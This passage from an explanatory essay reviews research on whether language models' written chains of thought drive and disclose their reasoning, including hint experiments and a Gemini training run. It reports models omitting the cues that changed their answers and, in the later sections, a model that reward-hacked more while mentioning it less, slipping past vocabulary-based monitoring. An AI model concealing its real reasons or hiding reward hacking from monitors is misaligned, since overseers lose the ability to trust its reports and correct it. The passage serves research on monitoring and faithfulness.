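Much of the trend reflects ability, because a model that can't carry out swaps can't carry a false row forward either. Across all 25 models, following the edit correlated with writing correct rows at 0.99. But when Xin counted only problems where the model's own rows had been correct up to the edit, the smallest chat-trained Qwen3 followed the edit 44% of the time, compared with almost 100% for the largest. In models with at least 4 billion weights, training after pre-training made a difference of less than three points. Xin had switched off the models' reasoning mode, so these results provide little evidence about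 reward training for long chains.

Without written rows, all the models that could do the task could only guess when there were four or more swaps. With two swaps, accuracy rose with model size, from 9% to 58% in the chat-trained Qwen3 models. A shallow circuit can in principle solve the four-box task for any number of swaps, so the models needed their chains because of what they had learned, not because of a theoretical limit.

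This fits with the results of Lanham and colleagues. Their largest model could answer 96% of the easy science questions without a chain, and a chain adds little there. As models improve, they can do more tasks without a chain. On a task that is still too long for one pass, a better model uses its written results more consistently. Xin expects models to rely less on short chains as they learn to do more swaps internally. The largest model in the experiment had 14 billion weights, so we don't know how long a task the strongest models of late 2026 can do in one pass.

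A model has to rely on its written steps to solve a task that is too long for one pass. It may also rely on them for a task it could in principle solve in one pass, as Qwen3 models did when adding numbers in tests by He and colleagues.

### Corrected errors

*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) gives a good reason to doubt that an unchanged answer after a planted error shows that the model ignored its text. The researchers altered the chains of nine reasoning models with up to 32 billion weights, on problems that all nine had solved. Some changes were misleading, such as a false mathematical fact, and others were noise, such as random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. They then sampled eight continuations from each altered chain.

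In most cases, more than half of the continuations still reached the right answer. Larger models recovered more reliably, and early changes did more harm. The inserted text clearly affected what the models wrote, even when it didn't change the answer. After many of the changes, they wrote phrases like "wait" or "let me check", and noise or errors could make a chain more than three times as long. A test of reliance that only checks whether the answer changes would miss these effects and give the models a low score.

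Whether a model can recover depends on the error. A wrong number in a mathematics problem contradicts the question, which the model can still consult. An altered row of boxes looks as plausible as the right one, and the model could detect the change only by repeating all the earlier swaps. Xin uses this difference to explain why larger models can recover better from errors in mathematics but also be more likely to follow an altered row.

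Jia and Mu tried to separate silent disregard from correction by having another language model classify the continuations that reached the right answer. It classified from 4% to 89% of them as silent disregard, depending on its instructions. These tests therefore give no firm estimate of how often models ignore an error.

Paraphrasing the chain of thought made little difference in 2023, but von Recum and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy in reasoning models. The paraphrased chains contained fewer expressions of doubt, and the models then wrote less. A tentative style may make the model more likely to check its work, much as a well-placed "Wait" did in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, so the drop in accuracy doesn't require a hidden code in the original wording.

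### Text the model would not have written

A more general objection is that an edited chain may be unlike anything the model would produce, so the model's reaction may be weak evidence of how it normally behaves. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested this in scenarios where a model had to decide whether to expose private information. They inserted sentences that expressed doubt or suggested alternatives, either handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from the same model in a different context. All three kinds had little effect on the decision.

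The researchers then let the model continue many times from the same point and selected continuations that expressed the same ideas as the inserted text. These changed the decision far more than the inserted text did. Since all the earlier text was identical, the difference had to come from the newly written sentence. Tests that insert text the model didn't write can therefore underestimate how much it relies on its written steps. They might also overestimate this if an inserted claim is more forceful than anything the model would write when unsure.

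Models often write a deleted step again later, and resampling also helps with this problem. Macar and colleagues kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared anywhere in the chain. Statements of a plan were hard to remove this way, but removing them had a large effect, which a single deletion could have missed.

A failed attempt in a chain of thought can apparently influence later steps even after the model has abandoned it. When *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) deleted failed attempts from chains and had the models continue, accuracy improved.

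### Which steps matter

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, used resampling to measure the importance of every step without changing the text. They sampled 50 continuations before and after each step and compared how often the model arrived at its original final answer:

$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

*V*(*s*) is the chance of reaching that answer from the text so far, *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the chance after adding step *a*, and the difference *A* is the step's advantage. In one geometry problem, the model wrote two similar remarks about a possible mistake. A general remark about the problem's set-up didn't change the chance, but a remark about the coordinates of one point raised it from 52% to 94%, an advantage of 0.42.

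In the mathematics solutions Qwen3-1.7B wrote without its reasoning mode, fewer than one step in 40 changed the chance by clearly more than 0.1. In reasoning mode, an even smaller share did.

The researchers then tested whether language models could pick out these steps by reading the chain. The best untrained judge scored about a ninth of the highest score possible given the noise in the measurements. Training helped mainly on solutions with a wrong answer. Of the 0.5% of steps that trained judges rated most important, 55% to 60% were consequential in those solutions, compared with only 8% to 16% in solutions with a correct answer. The study didn't test human judges, who might do better, but its results give little support for trusting a step because it reads like a breakthrough.

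A step can be necessary even if it has no advantage, because advantage only shows where the outcome was still uncertain. A model that always tracks the five cups correctly has a 100% chance of success before it writes the first row, so no row can raise that chance, but the model still needs the rows. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the similar example of a long multiplication that a model can do reliably but still has to carry out.

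For the same reason, one conclusion of Du and colleagues seems too strong. In reasoning mode, 61% of solutions had a high chance of success from the first step, up from 24%, and they describe such problems as effectively solved before the response begins. But the sampled continuations include the rest of the chain, so a high chance at the start means the model will probably solve the problem by writing, which doesn't show that it already has the answer.

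Bachmann and colleagues also gave weaker models the beginning of a stronger model's chain. As little as the first 20% let them solve competition problems they had previously failed. Only text passed between the models, so the chain must have contained something that helped them reach the answer.

### Writing on after settling on an answer

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for the moment when an answer becomes fixed, in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. At many points in each chain, they compared three predictions of the final answer:

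- A probe predicted it from the model's activations.
- The model itself had to answer immediately.
- Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the chain so far and reported which answer it indicated, if any.

On MMLU questions, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning, long before Gemini could find an answer in the text. On the graduate-level GPQA questions, all three began near chance and improved gradually. The contrast was sharper for DeepSeek-R1 than for GPT-OSS.

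One MMLU question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave more than 90% to one option from the start. DeepSeek-R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction stayed the same. On a question about Python, the probe's prediction changed when the chain reached a difference between two versions of the language.

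In 215 of 522 MMLU chains, the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. Reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking occurred in 2% of the steps in these chains, compared with 4.5% in the others. So such remarks are a sign of real uncertainty, though not a reliable one. The researchers found that neither the remark nor the change in the probe's prediction consistently came first.

A probe can detect information that the model never uses, as the experiments on rhymes showed. That is less of a worry here because the model itself produced the forced answers. Ending DeepSeek-R1's chains as soon as the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of the original accuracy. The remaining text was therefore mostly unnecessary, though a different continuation might still have changed the answer.

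### What this means for gpm's claim

gpm's claim suggests a picture in which each written step is a step of the deduction. On the MMLU questions that DeepSeek-R1 settled at once, that picture is wrong. Whatever reasoning or recall produced the answer took place in the forward passes over the question, and the written steps came afterwards. The claim survives as a description of output, but the order of the tokens no longer shows the order of the reasoning.

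The idea that the answer depends on the written steps fits much better when the task is too long for one pass. Xin's larger models worked out each new row from the one already written, whether or not that row was correct, so the text was part of the computation.

If a model's answer relies little on the written steps, that is not evidence that the model isn't reasoning. Claude 3.5 Haiku got from Dallas to Texas to Austin without writing "Texas". Writing the state's name might have made no difference to the answer, even though the answer depended on an inference.

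## Whether the written steps state the real reasons

An answer can depend on a chain of thought that leaves out the real reason for the answer, as with the job applicant who had gone to school with the manager. Readers can't detect the omission from the chain alone, because they don't know what else influenced the model. Researchers therefore introduce an influence themselves and check whether it appears in the chain.

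### The hint experiment

One question in MMLU asks what percentage of Americans said in 2019 that it was very important to have free media without government censorship. The experiment goes like this:

1. Ask the model the question and record its answer.
2. Pick one of the wrong options, here B (60%), and ask again with a cue that points to it. In this example, the cue was a sentence giving B as the correct answer, according to an answer key that someone had accessed without permission.
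3. Keep the case if the model gave a different answer the first time and now chooses B.
4. Check whether the chain of thought mentions the cue.

DeepSeek-R1 wrote that the user had given it a hint from the answer key and that it should use the hint, which counts as disclosure. If it had only discussed American attitudes to the press and then chosen B, that would have counted as an omission. The disclosure rate is the share of the kept cases in which the model mentions the cue.

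The two runs differ only in the cue, so a changed answer is good evidence that the cue caused the change. The experiment can't detect influences that nobody planted, which are the ones a reader would most like to know about.

The method goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) by Turpin, Michael and colleagues. They added cues to difficult reasoning tasks, such as a pattern in the position of the right answers or a suggestion from a supposed authority. The cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention them.

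Those models predate today's reasoning models. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with two of these in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Anthropic, 2025). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), the cue appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written steps in only 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and in DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

### Twelve open models

Young then ran the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of cue. On average, the cues changed between 20% and 45% of a model's answers, depending on the model. The main grader, another language model called Claude Sonnet 4, classified the chain as acknowledging the cue in 69.7% of 10,276 cases where the cue had changed the answer.

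The rate varied greatly with the kind of cue. The last column comes from a second grader, which looked for typical phrases first and passed the unclear cases to a panel of three language models:

| What the cue said about the wrong answer | Disclosed, by Claude's judgement (%) | Disclosed, by phrases and panel (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9 | 97.3 |
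| The question's metadata lists it as the answer | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grading system expects it | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4 | 88.4 |

The sixth cue moved the wrong answer to the first position. It changed few answers and added no text that a grader could look for.

In Young's study, Claude judged that models omitted social cues most often and cues that suggested cheating least often. Young had expected them to omit subtle cues, such as metadata, more often than obvious ones. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Perhaps models mention improper or harmful cues because they stand out, and omit plausible ones because they fit into the argument.

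Models also differed widely in how often they acknowledged the cues, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size explained almost none of the variation, and two models with 32 billion weights had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%. A single model's rate could also vary widely by cue. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged the grading system cue in 96.4% of cases but the professor cue in only 24.2%.

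DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% for acknowledging cues, nearly twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests that more explicit cues, a possible update to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgement may explain the difference. A single score therefore can't establish how often a model states its real reasons.

### What counts as mentioning a cue

The two graders disagreed most about the professor. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), the phrase-based method counted 883 chains as acknowledging the professor when Claude did not, and only two the other way round. They disagreed on 885 of 2,034 cases, so they agreed on about 56.5%. If each had given its yeses at random, at the same overall rate, they would have agreed on about 53.7%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance two graders achieve:

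$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}}=\frac{0.565-0.537}{1-0.537}\approx 0.06$$

Even for the cue about the grading system, where the graders agreed most, kappa was only 0.42 (1 would mean perfect agreement).

Much of the disagreement probably arises because the graders applied different tests. The phrase-based method accepts any chain that contains a phrase like "the professor said", while Claude had to decide whether the chain depended on the cue to reach its answer. A chain that mentions the professor's opinion and then argues for the same answer from the subject matter passes the first test but can fail the second. The second test also combines disclosure with reliance, and a grader can't reliably judge reliance from the text alone.

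The choice of grader also changes which models look most open. Qwen3.5-27B came first by the phrase-based method and seventh when Claude graded the chains, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. Young did not have people label a sample of the chains, so it is unclear which grader was more accurate.

A better reader might not solve the problem. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) used five sets of chains already labelled as faithful or unfaithful. They call a chain faithful if its text reflects how the model computed its answer, a meaning close to disclosure. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on faithful and unfaithful chains, on which guessing scores 0.5.

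A language model that read only the text of Qwen3's chains scored between 0.44 and 0.67. A classifier that used Qwen3's activations averaged 0.75. It tracked how strongly the activations pointed towards certain words, layer by layer, as the chain progressed. The comparison somewhat favours the classifier, because it had learned from labelled examples. Still, the result fits the idea that a chain can read well while omitting the factor that mattered.

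### The reasoning and the visible answer

In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), a program searched both the chain of thought and the answer shown to the user for words linked to each cue, such as "professor" or "leaked". It covered 10,506 cases in which the model had chosen the cue's answer:

| Where the cue's words appeared | Cases | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chain and answer | 3,402 | 32.4 |
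| Chain only | 5,820 | 55.4 |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8 |

Someone who reads only the answers would miss most of the acknowledgements. GPT-OSS-120B used the cue's words in 93% of its chains but in none of its 819 answers. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-27B usually repeated the acknowledgements from their chains in their answers.

In one anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash correctly reasoned that the right main bronchus is wider and more vertical than the left, which made A the right answer. It then noted that the answer key listed C, switched to C, and gave the user only the letter. Answers that gave only a letter made up most of the omissions that Young read in the models with the widest gaps. They are weak evidence of concealment, because the prompt's instruction was to select exactly one answer.

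In a more troubling case, DeepSeek-R1 was asked which complication is less likely in diabetic patients with a catheter. Its chain cited evidence against the option that the cue suggested. Its answer still gave that option, justified by an explanation about diluted urine that appeared nowhere in the chain and so played no visible part in the decision.

Young hypothesizes that reward training encourages this gap because it rewards correct, tidy answers without checking whether they match the chain. The experiment did not test this, because Young compared finished models, which differ in many other ways.

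The 11.8% figure for cases with no mention anywhere is uncertain because it comes from a word search. The search words included "source", "pattern" and "consistent", which also occur in ordinary reasoning, so the search may count some chains as mentioning a cue they don't discuss. It would also miss a paraphrase such as "the person who asked seems knowledgeable". When Claude judged nearly the same cases, it found no acknowledgement in about 30%. For the professor cue, the word search found no mention in 2.4% of cases, while Claude found no acknowledgement in 46%.

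It is also unclear which cases belong in the count. Young describes them as cases where the answer matched the cue instead of the truth, which doesn't require the model to have answered differently without the cue. If the count includes wrong answers the model would have given anyway, some of the chains left nothing out.

### Whether an omission makes a chain unfaithful

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects to calling a chain unfaithful merely because it omits a hint. A forward pass combines many influences at once, and a few sentences can't list them all, so the chain may be an incomplete account of the computation without being false.

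The researchers first reproduced the usual result in three models with 3 to 8 billion weights, where at least 80% of the chains that came with a changed answer did not mention the cue. They then replaced these chains with three dots to test whether the models relied on them. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many of the set-ups, and in up to 72% with two larger models.

The paper's most informative test separates two routes by which a cue can affect an answer. The cue can act directly, when the model reads it in the prompt, or indirectly, by changing the chain that the model then reads. Let *x* be the plain question and *c* the chain the model wrote for it, and let *xₕ* and *cₕ* be the question with the cue and the chain written for that. If *p* is the probability of the answer that the cue suggests, the two effects are

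$$\text{direct}=p(x_h,c)-p(x,c)\qquad\text{indirect}=p(x,c_h)-p(x,c)$$

Suppose a model gives option B a probability of 10% after the plain question and its original chain. Adding the professor's opinion to the question while keeping that chain raises the probability to 40%, a direct effect of 30 points. Using the plain question with the chain the model wrote after reading the opinion gives 35%, an indirect effect of 25 points. The question omits the opinion in this second comparison, so any influence must come through the chain.

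With the professor cue, all three small models showed a clear indirect effect through the chains on every set of questions, even though the chains did not mention the professor. The chains therefore helped determine the answers, rather than only being added after the model had chosen. But when the cue was in the metadata, Qwen3-32B's chains made the suggested answer less likely, which was the opposite of the expected effect.

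This is good evidence that the model relies on its written steps, but it does little to show that the steps disclose what influenced the answer. A chain can transmit the professor's influence without mentioning the professor. The reader then sees an argument for B that did help produce the answer B, but no sign that the model would have argued for something else without the professor.

The paper also argues that many omissions come from limited space, because models mention the cue more often when they get more attempts. Gemma-3-4B mentioned the professor in at least one of 16 chains almost 90% of the time. Like pass@k, this measure can't fall as attempts are added. If each chain had just a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, 16 chains would include a mention about 90% of the time, but someone reading a single chain would usually see no mention. Extra attempts hardly helped the small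 models mention the other two cues, metadata and black squares that marked an option, so chance or limited space doesn't seem to explain those omissions.

The researchers' automatic grader was also poor at detecting mentions of the cue. Only 36% of the chains it flagged actually mentioned the cue, and it flagged only 31% of all the chains that did. The researchers repeated two of their tests on chains that contained none of the cue's words and reached the same conclusions.

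Part of the dispute is about the word "faithful", since the paper mainly defends reliance, while the hint experiments measure disclosure.

### Testing the reasons a model does give

In a hint experiment, researchers look for a known reason that the model left out. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, propose starting from the reasons given in the chain of thought. The researcher changes whatever was described there as decisive and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as those reasons imply.

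Suppose a model recommends the second of two job applicants and writes in its chain of thought that the only obstacle to choosing the first is a lack of management experience. A researcher then adds ten years of management experience to the first application and changes nothing else. If the model still recommends the second applicant, the stated reason did not decide the original recommendation.

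In the formal version, a chain scores 0 if it explains the difference between the model's behaviour on the two prompts and −1 if it doesn't. A developer could use the score to measure disclosure or add it to a training objective. Training could then improve consistency by making the model either describe its behaviour more accurately or behave as it had described.

The proposal can test any reason that a model gives, so it isn't limited to planted cues. It also detects stated reasons that had no effect, which hint experiments miss. But passing the test doesn't show that the account is complete. If a model's recommendation depended on both management experience and the manager's old school, it might change when the experience changed, and the model would then pass without mentioning the school.

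A model can also fail this test when its stated reason was real. If the first applicant also had poor references, the model might reject that applicant with or without the experience, even though the lack of experience was a real reason. Pres, Li and colleagues report no results for this test, so we don't yet know how often reasoning models would pass it.

### What training does to the text

If models leave their reasons out of their chains of thought, developers might try to train them to write better ones. That training could change the text without changing the models' behavior.

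In an example Google reported in October 2026, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered a model's written reasoning as well (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). The shortcuts were a form of reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task as intended, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem.

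Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). They come from a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the course of training:

- words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the chains
- signs of reward hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent
- the share of hacks that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%

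Someone who monitored the model by its vocabulary would have concluded that it was cheating much less, when it was probably cheating more. If hacks grew by the same 26% as the signs, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 at the end. Hacks the model didn't mention would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it discussed would have fallen only from 89 to 80.

A model can avoid a penalty for writing about a shortcut either by not taking the shortcut or by not mentioning it. If the shortcut still earns a reward, taking it without mentioning it scores higher. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the chain of thought, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the start. This supports Google's explanation that penalising the text caused the change. Google cites the episode as a reason for its policy of not penalising what a model writes in its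 reasoning.

Leaving the chain of thought out of the reward doesn't guarantee that a model will disclose its real reasons, though. Young reports that when Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning in a setting where exploiting hints was rewarded, the models exploited them more but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Rewarding only correct answers had improved disclosure at first, but the gain was modest and soon levelled off.

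Researchers at OpenAI expect the problem to get worse. Their paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two abilities that could make chains less useful to a monitor. One is solving problems without a chain, which improves as base models get better at predicting text and with some changes in architecture. The other is controlling what goes into the chain, which can increase with reward training and with training on text written by models. The researchers acknowledge that measuring these abilities does not directly measure disclosure. A model that can control its chain need not use that ability to hide anything.

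A model's ability to control its chain of thought can go unnoticed. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has unusually strong control, but nobody knew this when Google released it because the relevant benchmark did not yet exist.

### Carrying a computation without describing it

If a model doesn't write down its real reasons, that doesn't show that its reasoning happens outside the tokens, so poor disclosure doesn't refute gpm's claim that reasoning reduces to choosing tokens. Written steps can help a model reach an answer even if they don't accurately report why it gave that answer.

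A chain of thought can help produce an answer without accurately describing how the model reached it. Suppose a bookkeeper enters a £5,000 bribe as "consulting" and adds up the column. The label is false, but changing the figure would still change the total. The chains influenced by the unmentioned professor worked in the same way. The five cups are a simpler case, because each written row helps to produce the next but doesn't include any reason why the model wrote it.

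None of the six premises behind gpm's claim requires the written steps to include the real reasons for choosing them. Whether a line follows from earlier lines doesn't depend on why the writer chose them. A mathematician may try to prove a theorem because of a rumour that it is true, leave the rumour out of the paper, and still give a valid proof.

The hint experiments show a different failure. The hints point to wrong answers, so unless the answer key is mistaken, a chain that argues for a hinted answer on the merits must contain a false statement or a step that doesn't follow. A model that wrote such a chain was therefore not drawing from a distribution of correct solutions. That is a problem for the premises that a model can compute the right probabilities and that training can find such a model. gpm can accept this result and reply that the model had the wrong distribution.

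Poor disclosure does refute a stronger idea that people easily attach to gpm's claim, that the written steps contain all of a model's reasons. The rules of deduction allow many next lines and don't determine which one the model writes. When a professor's opinion changes which argument the model writes, the opinion has its effect in the forward passes, and the written steps need not show it. Someone could therefore check every line and still not know why the model argued for that conclusion.

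A sensible chain of thought is not enough to explain a model's behaviour. How much this matters depends on the task. Lean, a proof checker, gives the same result whether the model worked out a proof or copied it from a leaked file. A recommendation about two job applicants has no such check, so an employer who relies on the stated reasons could miss an unstated one, such as an applicant's link to the manager's old school.
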